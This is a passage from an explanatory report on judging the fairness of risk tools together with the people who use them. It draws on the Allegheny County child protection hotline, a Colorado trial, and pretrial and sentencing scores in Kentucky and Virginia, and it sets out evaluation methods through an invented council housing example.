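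Other analyses of the county found less change. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the tool did not significantly change the disparities that existed before its introduction. Like Cheng and colleagues, they found much smaller disparities for staff using the tool than for the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues' findings may differ partly because their baseline starts in 2010, while the revised comparison starts in 2015. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the gap was unusually small in the quarter before the tool arrived. They also count reports, whereas Stapleton and colleagues count children.

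In Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly results, the overall screening gap dropped sharply when the county introduced the tool, then rebounded. The drop lasted only among high-risk reports (scores of 18 to 20), where the gap fell by 6.0 points from an earlier 9.2. The evidence for a lasting change is therefore strongest where the default applies and weaker for the hotline as a whole.

Two of the three authors have a stake in the result. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data consultancy. They disclose all of this. Their stake is a reason to give weight to the independent analyses that found a smaller change or none, but it does not invalidate the estimates.

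### How a default can narrow one gap and widen another

The default narrowed the gap among high-scoring reports, although the tool alone would have widened the gap overall. Both can happen because Black children get high scores more often. In an invented example, 30% of reports about Black children and 20% of reports about white children have high scores. Staff always investigate 40% of the other reports about Black children and 35% of those about white children.

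| High-scoring reports investigated | All reports about Black children | All reports about white children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool: 60% for Black children, 50% for white children | 46% | 38% | 8 points |
| Default, with supervisors overriding 30% for both groups | 49% | 42% | 7 points |
| Default, with no overrides | 58% | 48% | 10 points |

The default narrows the gap by removing the difference in how staff treat high-scoring reports. But it also leads to more investigations of high-scoring families, who are more often Black, and this widens the gap. The overall effect in the example depends on how often supervisors override the default. A county that banned overrides to make decisions more consistent could have a larger gap than before it adopted the tool.

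Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng and colleagues' exercise is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide without people. This is a good reason not to use the 20-point or 17.9-point gap as a measure of the harm the tool has done. Families never experienced that gap, and only a comparison with the earlier staff decisions can show whether the tool helped or harmed them.

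But the hypothetical concerns what would happen if the county removed the staff. Cheng and colleagues chose it because critics fear that a county short of money might one day do so, although Allegheny County says it never uses the tool that way. The hypothetical also shows how much the results depend on staff overrides, which the county could restrict without formally automating anything. Cheng and colleagues contrast the hotline with courts where judges' overrides of risk scores widened racial gaps, so a county cannot assume that its staff will narrow them.

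### What staff did with wrong scores

A technical fault let researchers test how much staff relied on the tool. For more than a year after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long record could appear to have little or none, and staff did not know. Most of the scores they saw were still right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to switch the default on or off.

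De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In the later paper of the same name, Fogliato and colleagues found that staff usually caught cases whose risk the tool had underestimated. They also found slight automation bias where the default applied, but no difference between racial groups in how staff overrode the tool.

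Staff may not have spotted the errors. They could see the correct records and hear the caller, so if they mostly relied on those, their decisions would fit the correct score better than the wrong one. But they did not ignore the tool, since their decisions moved closer to its scores after the launch.

Reliance also varied with experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared senior call screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the launch, with junior screeners, who had started later and handled at least 300. Senior staff recommended investigation more often for reports with the same score and similar characteristics, while junior staff's decisions followed the scores more closely. The study found no evidence that senior staff were better at compensating for the fault, or that the effect of experience differed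 by the child's race. It attributed the racial gap at a given score to other features of the reports, including how often the fault had affected them.

People who stayed in a stressful job for years may differ from newcomers in ways unrelated to the tool, so the comparison does not prove that experience reduces reliance. But a county with high staff turnover should expect its decisions to change as senior staff leave, even if it never updates the tool. An evaluation from the first two years may then not apply to the staff who work there later.

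### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties that randomly assigned families to be screened with or without the tool. The paper, which is unrelated to the hiring study with a similar title, covers 4,681 children whose families came to the county's attention between November 2020 and March 2022. The staff team could see a score from 1 to 20 for about half the families, and the same screen without a score for the rest. Families who were reported again kept their original assignment.

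Like the one in Allegheny County, the tool predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, but high scores did not trigger a default decision. Teams of about five people discussed each report and had to agree on what to do. They recorded looking at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later injury admissions on average. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% lower to 2% higher. A broader index of six kinds of hospital visit was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations, a difference that was significant at the 5% level.

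Teams with the tool investigated different families than teams without it, including more children with recent injuries, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. Their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left staff more time to think about the current allegation, which the tool did not use. If they are right, the tool helped even though staff did not simply follow its scores, and measuring how often staff agreed with it would have missed the benefit.

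This trial allows a comparison of all three gaps. Grimon and Mills used actual decisions for staff alone and for staff with the tool. For the tool alone, they ranked the children in the control group by score and assumed that the county would investigate the top 30%, the same share that staff investigated. The gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller for staff with the tool than for the tool alone, although some estimates are imprecise. Staff without the tool showed no clear disparity against Hispanic or low-income children, but following the tool alone would have meant investigating significantly more of both.

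The results for Black children are much less certain. Without the tool, staff investigated them at a rate 20 percentage points higher than other children. Access to the tool reduced the investigation rate for Black children by an estimated 13 points, but this estimate is imprecise because the trial included only about 170 of them. The most striking result, a 60-point gap among low-scoring children that almost disappeared with the tool, comes from groups that may have had as few as 23 children. An earlier draft reported that the reductions in health disparities were jointly highly significant, but this finding was traced to a problem with a software command and withdrawn.

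Vaithianathan's research centre built this tool too, and the trial is part of a research programme she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. Because the trial used random assignment and outside hospital data, its main result is harder to bias than a before-and-after comparison. But it cannot show what Allegheny County's tool did, because it took place in a single county with few Black families, where teams made the decisions and there was no default decision.

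### Why a smaller gap may not mean better decisions

Hotline staff can mistakenly investigate a family that poses no danger, which may be intrusive and frightening, or mistakenly leave a child in a dangerous home, which can be fatal. A racial gap in investigations does not show how often either mistake happens. An investigation is also not always a burden, since it can lead to services that a family wants.

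If the reported children in one group are more often in danger, staff who treat children in the same danger alike will still investigate that group more often. Investigating more safe children from the other group could close the gap, but it would protect nobody.

The difficulty is that nobody observes which children are in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues use foster care within six months as a proxy. They estimate that the gap between Black and white children with the same potential for maltreatment fell from about 9–10 points to 6–7 after the county introduced the tool. This suggests that part of the earlier gap was unwarranted and that a smaller unwarranted gap remains. They also calculated how often each kind of mistake occurred. These figures appear to be shares of all discretionary reports:

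| Outcome | Group | Before the tool | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but a child enters foster care within six months | White | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| | Black | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigation, but no child enters foster care within six months | White | 37.0% | 35.6% |
| | Black | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigation, but no allegation substantiated | White | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| | Black | 24.8% | 20.2% |

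Every figure fell, and Rittenhouse and colleagues infer that decisions improved for both groups. But missed cases fell by 22% for white children and only 11% for Black children. Reports about Black children were 2.0 times as likely to be missed cases before the tool and 2.3 times afterwards. Chance might explain that increase, but the gap in investigations can narrow without the relative gap in missed cases narrowing too. The researchers think the tool mainly led staff to investigate more white families at high risk of removal. If so, the gap in investigations narrowed partly because staff found more white children in danger, rather than because Black families were spared needless investigations.

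Foster care is also a questionable proxy because the child protection system decides who enters it. If investigators remove Black children more readily than white children in similar danger, a hotline that investigates more Black families will look more accurate than it is. And if an investigation leads to help that keeps a child safely at home, the investigation counts as a mistake under this measure. Rittenhouse and colleagues assume that any bias in removals did not change when the tool was introduced. This is plausible because investigators did not see the score, but even if true, it would not make the proxy fair.

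The original tool predicted repeat reports and foster care placement, and staff in Cheng and colleagues' interviews objected to using either outcome. They said that repeat reports can come from feuding ex-partners, and that some children enter foster care because of conflict with their parents rather than abuse. Call screeners were also judging the child's present situation, such as whether there was food in the house and whether the child was safe, which may have little to do with foster care two years later.

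It is also unclear whether the tool alone or staff using it made more accurate decisions overall. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. A decision not to investigate was correct if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone was more accurate by this measure than staff using it, at 51.0% against 46.5%. In the revised data, staff using the tool were more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the comparison supports a clear conclusion.

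The hospital records in Colorado avoid part of this problem because the child protection agency does not create them. But they miss neglected children who never go to hospital, and some families seek care more readily than others. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in hospital visits overall, which makes it less likely that families had stopped seeking care. Comparing similar records for Allegheny County by race, before and after the county adopted the tool, would help to show whether the smaller gap there left Black and white children safer.

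## Pretrial risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia: uneven use by judges

Unlike Allegheny County's hotline staff, who worked in one office under the same rules, a state's judges work in separate courts, often with very different defendants, and each can decide how much weight to give a risk score. When Kentucky began recommending release for most defendants, judges in mainly white rural counties responded more than judges elsewhere, and white defendants gained more as a result. In Virginia, judges used risk scores in sentencing but were often lenient with young defendants with high risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared the two states in a policy brief and concluded that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

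### What Kentucky's score recommended

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. If the judge sets money bail, the defendant has to post it to get out. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges who could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that hearings in large urban courts last only two to five minutes. Kentucky's judges usually decide by phone, without the defendant present.

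A pretrial risk score ranks defendants by their predicted chance of missing court or being arrested again. From March 2011 to mid-2013, Kentucky used a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. Having another case pending added 7 points to a defendant's score, for example, while an earlier misdemeanour conviction and the lack of a verified local address added 2 each. Scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. Court officers told the judge the risk level but not the exact score.

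In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The cut-off was a political choice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) reports that 90% of cases fell below it, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of all scores below 14.

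### Who gained from the recommendation

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the law professor Megan Stevenson, was the first study of the reform. It compared decisions over time and found that white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Stevenson attributes this to regional differences between judges, not to the score being more biased than the judges' own discretion. Judges in predominantly white rural counties loosened their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. When her analysis accounted for differences in how each circuit court changed over time, it found no change in racial disparities.

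The reform's overall effect also faded, with more than half of the initial improvement gone by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways". The Intercept reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Albright studied the first two years in more detail, using the first bail decision in each case from March 2011 to June 2013. (The paper gives the sample as about 131,000 cases in one place and 142,089 in another.) The new recommendation covered only low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, so she used high-risk defendants as a comparison group. She subtracted the change in their rate of "lenient bail" (release without money bail) from the change for everyone else, the method that Rittenhouse and colleagues used for removals in Allegheny County. Albright made the calculation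 separately by race:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Effect of the recommendation | +17.5 points | +9.4 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 13 to 22 points | 2 to 17 points |
| Implied rate afterwards | about 49% | about 39% |

In a combined analysis, the two effects differed by 8.0 points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 15. White defendants therefore very probably gained more, but how much more is uncertain. Before the law, Black and white defendants with the same score had received lenient bail at similar rates.

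A test of the recommendation alone would have found little racial disparity. If judges had always followed it, and had set money bail for everyone at high risk, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because more of them had high scores. That implies an impact ratio of about 0.96. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points. Judges with the recommendation produced a wider gap than the recommendation alone would have, and a wider gap than judges did before the law. Cheng and colleagues found the reverse at the Allegheny hotline.

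Albright's design has some weaknesses. She had less than three months of records from before the law, because Kentucky had changed the checklist in March 2011. The law required police to stop making arrests for many misdemeanours, so she excluded those offences. It also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before, so part of the measured effect may come from the score itself.

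In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already consulted the risk level in about 80% of cases. She compares defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, before and after the law. After allowing for judges who had not consulted the level, she finds that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, from a base of 16%. The race results are no longer among the paper's main findings, so the figures in the table come from the 2024 version.

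Albright thinks the recommendation gave judges political cover. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out. With a recommendation from the legislature, she can share the blame for a release that goes wrong. The results fit this explanation, but the court records don't show judges' motives, and some judges may have thought they should do what the legislature asked. Decisions changed a lot while the checklist stayed the same, so a component evaluation of the score would have given the same result before and after the law.

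### How a gap can appear when every judge is even-handed

Two mechanisms could produce Kentucky's gap. Individual judges might follow the recommendation more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same score. Or each judge might treat both groups alike, but the judges who follow the recommendation most often might work in areas where few Black people live.

An invented state with two counties shows how uneven uptake works. Every defendant has the same low risk score, and the judge in each county grants lenient bail to 30% of defendants, regardless of race. A reform then introduces a recommendation of lenient bail for everyone. Both judges still ignore race, but the rural judge raises her rate to 60%, while the city judge's rate rises only to 35%.

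| County | Rate after the reform | White defendants given lenient bail | Black defendants given lenient bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 60% | 540 of 900 | 60 of 100 |
| City | 35% | 210 of 600 | 140 of 400 |
| Whole state | | 750 of 1,500 (50%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

A 10-point gap has appeared across the state, although neither county has one. Its size depends on how differently the judges in the two counties respond and how unevenly the two groups of defendants are spread between them. The rural county has 60% of the white defendants but only 20% of the Black defendants, so the gap is (0.60 − 0.20) × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.10.

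The statewide totals would be the same if both judges gave lenient bail to 50% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants, so an evaluator has to look at each judge's decisions to tell the mechanisms apart. The mechanisms also need different remedies. In the invented state, reviewing each judge for racial bias would find nothing, and the useful question is why the city judge ignores the recommendation. Closing the gap is not always an improvement. If the rural judge went back down to 35%, the gap would close, but 250 more people would face money bail or detention and nobody in the city would be better off.

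Judges' uneven use of the scores accounts for most of the gap in Kentucky. When Albright compared Black and white defendants who had the same judge, the 8-point difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. The remaining 2 points or so could be chance or could reflect some judges treating the groups differently. Her paper's conclusion that judges "deviate from lenient recommendations more for Black defendants" is therefore true of Kentucky's judges as a group, but mostly not of individual judges.

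The uneven spread of Black defendants across Kentucky's counties made this possible. In more than half of the counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. Among the 114 judges who handled nearly all the cases, those whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher had a response to the recommendation that was about 4 points smaller.

The reason is less clear. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places expect the recommendation to protect them less from political criticism. She tested several other explanations, including judges' experience, contested elections, local crime rates and how often defendants had previously missed court. None of these explained the pattern away, but it was no longer statistically significant when she controlled for whether a county was rural. Judges in small counties may respond differently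 for reasons unrelated to race, such as lighter caseloads.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s, for sentencing rather than bail. Nonviolent offenders with low scores were recommended for diversion from jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range. Judges still made the final decision. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) measured the scores' influence by comparing offenders just above and just below a cut-off, who were almost equally risky but got different recommendations.

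Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed qualifying, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendations therefore influenced sentencing, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion and seemed to use the scores less over time.

Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the courts adopted the scores. Judges gave longer sentences to nonviolent offenders with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, and total incarceration stayed about the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges pick out the most dangerous people. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety or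 reduction in incarceration.

Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the score gave youth a lot of weight, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The researchers compared what happened to young defendants with a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation:

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Judges using the score | Judges following every recommendation |
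|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Judges' overrides thus prevented roughly three-quarters of the extra punishment that the recommendations implied for the young. Many of these judges probably knew the risk and chose leniency anyway, which a test would miss if it counted each override as a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research exaggerated judges' mistakes for this reason. They cite a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which replacing bail judges' decisions with an algorithm's could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. That estimate assumes that judges want only to prevent crime and would let the algorithm decide.

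The researchers also tested whether prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled out the benefit of imprisoning them. Instead, incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Reoffending is hard to predict, and even under ideal conditions their predictions explained less than 3% of its variation, although the scores did sort many defendants by risk.

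Black defendants had substantially higher scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial gaps across the state. They could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentence lengths relative to white defendants'. The racial gap did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges in these courts were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. This difference in leniency looks more like unequal treatment than Kentucky's gap does, although differences between courts can also produce a racial gap at a given score.

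Getting more judges to follow the tool would therefore have different effects in the two states. In Kentucky, always following the tool would have reduced the racial gap after the law from 9.3 points to 3.3. In Virginia, it would have sent many more young people to prison and might have slightly widened the racial gap, though the estimate for the gap is not robust.

### Do scores and overrides improve decisions?

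All of these studies depend on assumptions about what would have happened without a reform. A court can avoid that problem by randomly choosing which cases get a score, as the Colorado county did. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first field experiment of this kind, in which a judge received scores for randomly selected cases. The scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, which replaced Kentucky's checklist in July 2013. But a trial with one judge could not have detected the gap in Kentucky, which arose from differences between judges. Detecting it would take a trial in many courts, with results reported for each.

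*Public safety assessment: Predictive utility and differential prediction by race in Kentucky* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2020) examined how well the Public Safety Assessment predicts outcomes and whether its predictions differ by race. Even a perfect result from such a test of the tool alone would not show whether judges in Louisville and in rural counties give its scores the same weight.

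Evidence on risk scores from Texas is more encouraging. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared defendants booked just before and just after courts adopted a score. After adoption, judges released more people without money bail and detained fewer, and poor defendants seem to have accounted for most of the change. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, though nonviolent reoffending may have risen slightly. Together with Virginia's results, this suggests that a score can change who goes to jail without making the public noticeably safer.

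It is harder to tell whether a particular override was a good decision, because nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved. Researchers can estimate this for groups of defendants if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 6 of them miss court or are rearrested. A lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 10 of them miss court or are rearrested. The extra 20 releases then led to about 4 failures, a rate of 20%. Researchers could compare that rate with the failure rate among people the strict judge releases against the tool's advice, to see whether her overrides help to separate safer defendants from riskier ones. The comparison would not show whether she was right to be lenient for another reason, such as a defendant's youth.

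Like judges, the pretrial officers who administer these assessments override the recommendations. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) found that personal, professional and organisational pressures lead them to do so. An evaluation that starts with the recommendation the judge hears could miss these changes. Riley concludes that risk assessments are unlikely to guarantee racial or economic equity, or less incarceration, in the long term.

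### How much discretion judges should have

The main argument for discretion is that no rule can anticipate every case. Narayanan gives an example from Facebook, where a moderator could not persuade her manager to remove a plainly racist post because the rules did not cover its combination of picture and caption. Judges also have duties that a risk score leaves out, and Virginia's judges acted on one of them when they were lenient with young defendants. It would be hard to justify making the score binding when predictions are as weak as those in Virginia.

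The argument for limiting judges' discretion is that it can make a person's freedom depend on which judge takes the case. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, cite Harris County, Texas, where judges departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. A federal appeals court agreed that the county's cash-bail system violated the constitutional right to due process, because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that a risk tool can deliver reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from it. Kentucky's experience supports their view. Judges there could override the recommendation with a few words, and they gradually returned to their earlier practices.

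A legislature could require judges to give written reasons for being harsher than the tool recommends, but leave them free to be more lenient. In Kentucky, this would put pressure on the judges who kept setting money bail for low-risk defendants. In Virginia, judges could still be lenient with young defendants. But the rule would not prevent leniency that favours one group, such as the lighter sentences that some Virginia courts gave to white defendants with high scores.

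## Methods for evaluating the whole decision process

Researchers studied Kentucky's courts, Allegheny County's hotline and Barcelona's employment agency after the tools were in use, mostly from records that staff had kept for other purposes. An organisation that plans its evaluation in advance can decide what to record, and sometimes which staff get the tool first. It can choose from several methods:

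| Method | Data needed | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping stages and hazards | Interviews and documents | Where unfairness could enter | Whether it does, or how much |
| Logging | Tool output, staff decision and reason in every case | How often staff depart from the tool, and in which direction | Whether the recorded reason was the real one |
| Comparing groups stage by stage | The log, plus each person's group | Where a gap opens or closes | Whether the people compared were otherwise alike |
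| Random or staggered access | Decisions with and without the tool in the same period | What the tool changes | Why, or whether earlier decisions were fair |
| Observation and interviews | Access to staff and the people affected | How staff understand and use the tool | How common a practice is |
| Monitoring with thresholds | An up-to-date log | That a gap has changed | What changed it |

### Mapping stages and hazards

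Safety engineers list the ways a system could cause harm before anyone builds it. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts this practice to fairness. Analysts draw the process as a diagram, look for ways each step could treat people unfairly, rate each hazard and propose a change to the process. The rating combines impact, from none to critical, with likelihood, from rare to systemic. For example, a high-impact hazard that occurs regularly is a high risk, and a moderate-impact hazard that occurs occasionally is a medium risk.

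Two analysts working separately applied the method to recruitment at a Belgium-based manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a Swiss university school with about 150, then compared notes. They listed 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school. Only four of the 29 concerned AI, partly because people reviewed the applications at both organisations. An ordinary bias test would miss one of the four: if the school uses a language model to write interview questions, candidates who prepare with the same model may have an advantage.

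The analysts often found different hazards. At the manufacturer, one found 9 and the other found 13, with 7 in common, making 15 in total. Ecologists use the overlap between two surveys to estimate how many animals both missed. The same calculation here, 9 × 13 ÷ 7, gives about 17 hazards, two more than the analysts listed. For the school it gives 16 or 17, compared with 14 listed. The true numbers are probably higher, because analysts who know the same method tend to overlook the same things.

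The ratings are less reliable than the lists. Broccia and colleagues did not test whether other analysts would rate the hazards similarly, and they left calibration to later work. Analysts can also record a difference in treatment as justified, in which case it gets no risk rating, so it matters who makes that judgement. No job candidates took part. One director represented the manufacturer, and two human resources staff represented the school. They found the hazards relevant and most of the proposed remedies appropriate, but they were assessing a process they helped to run.

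Starting this way takes little time. The director spent about two and a half hours in meetings and the school's staff about four hours each, plus some emails. The method has now been tried in two real organisations, though only on paper and without any data on who was hired.

Brännström and colleagues used a stricter notation to map their recruitment firm. They drew each item of information as a "site" and each step that transforms it as a "channel". Analysts can then trace a bias forwards through every step that depends on it and a harm backwards from the person affected, and see where the two paths meet. The diagrams cannot contain loops, so if staff decisions become training data for the tool's next version, analysts would have to draw each version separately.

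### A council's housing tool: what to log and compare

Suppose a council uses a tool to recommend which applicants for social housing should get priority. An officer reviews every application and can override the tool in either direction. The council should log:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| Application | Date, office, whether it was complete, any help with the form |
| Tool | Version, inputs, score, recommendation, cut-off in force |
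| Review | A code for the officer, whether the officer could see the recommendation, the decision |
| Override | Direction, reason from a short list, who approved it |
| Result | Date and type of any offer of a home, any appeal and its outcome |
| Groups | Sex, age, ethnicity and disability, if the applicant answers; stored apart from the case file |

The council can then calculate an impact ratio for each stage. These are invented figures for one year:

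| Stage | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application complete | 5,000 of 5,500 (90.9%) | 5,000 of 6,250 (80.0%) | 0.88 |
| Tool recommends priority | 600 of 5,000 (12.0%) | 550 of 5,000 (11.0%) | 0.92 |
| Officer upholds the recommendation | 450 of 600 (75.0%) | 352 of 550 (64.0%) | 0.85 |
| Officer gives priority without one | 50 of 4,400 (1.14%) | 48 of 4,450 (1.08%) | 0.95 |
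| **Priority, of complete applications** | 500 of 5,000 (10.0%) | 400 of 5,000 (8.0%) | 0.80 |
| **Priority, of all applications** | 500 of 5,500 (9.1%) | 400 of 6,250 (6.4%) | 0.70 |

Evaluating the tool alone would give a ratio of 0.92. For everyone who applied, the ratio is 0.70, partly because the council sets aside incomplete forms before the tool runs.

Among complete applications, 100 fewer Bs than As get priority. If officers had upheld and added recommendations for Bs at the same rates as for As, about 463 Bs would have got priority instead of 400. By this calculation, the officers' decisions account for about 63 of the 100 and the tool for the other 37.

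The logged reasons can narrow the cause further. Officers rejected 198 recommendations for Bs and 150 for As. Suppose they gave "documents missing" as the reason for 110 of the Bs and 45 of the As. For all other reasons combined, they rejected 16% of the recommended Bs and 17.5% of the recommended As, so missing documents account for the whole difference. The council could help applicants get their documents and would not need to retrain the tool.

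Officers may choose whichever reason is quickest to enter, or may insist on documents more often when the applicant is a B. A second officer could check for this by reviewing a random sample of cases blind.

The ratios also don't account for need. If more As are homeless or seriously ill, equal rates of priority would be unfair to them. The council could ask an independent panel to assess need in a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, and then compare As and Bs with similar needs.

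### How many cases the council needs

To detect a difference between two selection rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 10% and 8%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 people per group. The council's 5,000 per group is enough, but a small employer could take decades to reach 3,200.

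Comparing groups of unequal size requires more people in total. If Bs made up only a tenth of applicants, the council would need about 1,640 Bs and 14,800 As, or about 16,400 people instead of 6,400. Larger differences can be detected with fewer people. Detecting the gap between 75% and 64% in upheld recommendations requires only about 270 recommended applicants per group, which the council would have after about six months.

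### Giving staff the tool at random

The stage ratios describe the process with the tool in place, so the council also needs decisions made without the tool to learn what it changed. The council could run the tool on every application but show officers the recommendation for only a random half. It would then have results for the tool alone, officers alone and officers with the tool, as researchers did in the Colorado child protection trial.

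The effect on the gap is

(A's rate − B's rate, with the tool) − (A's rate − B's rate, without it).

This subtraction combines the sampling error of four rates instead of two. Detecting a 2-point change in the gap would therefore require about four times as many people as detecting a 2-point gap, or roughly 26,000 in total, and the council would need more than two and a half years to reach that number. In one year, it could reliably detect only a change of about 3.2 points or more.

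Officers may also learn from the recommendations they see and apply the lesson to cases where the tool is hidden, which would make its effect look smaller. If the number of priority places is fixed, an extra place for someone in one half of the trial may take a place from someone in the other half.

Staggered access reduces the first problem. The council's offices would get the tool one after another, in random order, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison. Few organisations can train everyone at once, so the council may only need to draw lots for the order. But a council with eight offices has only eight units to compare, and one unusual office could distort the result.

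### Interviews, and who makes the fairness decisions

Interviews can reveal causes that nobody thought to log, such as the recruiters' belief that their ranking tool was a search tool. They can also show who decides what counts as fair. For *Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment* (2024), Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues interviewed 11 people who worked on algorithms in the Dutch public sector, in areas such as fraud detection and risk assessment. Developers were more involved than policymakers, civil servants and subject experts, so developers ended up making decisions and advising on policy, sometimes perhaps without the skills to do so.

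Policymakers and the staff who used the tools often could not interpret the tools' output and relied on developers to settle questions of fairness. Citizens were not involved at any stage. If Dankloff and colleagues are right, developers often choose by default which measure of bias a public body uses.

Eleven interviews cannot show how common this is, and people's accounts of who decides may differ from what happens. An evaluator can check these accounts against meeting records and logs. Dankloff and colleagues also propose a chart of the phases, people, roles, tasks and skills involved in a project. The council could use it to see, for example, whether anyone qualified was responsible for setting the tool's cut-off.

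### Monitoring with thresholds for action

Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring, with set procedures for when a disparity passes a threshold. The threshold and the interval between checks should be chosen carefully, because chance alone can trigger an investigation. If the council investigated whenever the monthly impact ratio fell below 0.80, this would happen roughly one month in seven, given about 417 complete applications per group each month and a true rate of 10% in both groups.

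Quarterly figures would give a false alarm only about once in 30 quarters. If the true ratio fell to 0.70, a quarterly check would still have about a five in six chance of detecting it. But the council might have to check dozens of ratios, for several groups and stages, so even a low false alarm rate for each would add up. It could decide in advance which few ratios would trigger automatic action, and investigate further when any of the others raised an alarm.

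The council also needs to decide what happens when a result falls below the threshold. For instance, it could decide that after one quarter below 0.80, the head of housing must examine the override reasons within a month, and that after two in a row, the council must suspend the rule or recommendation responsible. The council need not use 0.80, which Galdón-Clavell notes has no equivalent in EU or Spanish law.

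Nobody has settled how to evaluate the whole decision process well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held for NIST, the US standards institute. Participants complained that they lacked trusted standards, often did not know what to measure, and were unsure what to do when they found an anomaly. NIST (2026) lists among its open questions how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing.

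The review focuses on generative AI, and none of its six categories of monitoring specifically covers disparities between groups. US guidance may cover disparities even less in future. The White House has called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework, and in March NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its upcoming work.

Some organisations monitor anyway, including the UK employers that run monthly bias reviews. But a monthly check of the tool's output would not detect a change in how staff use it.

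### Where the published frameworks stand

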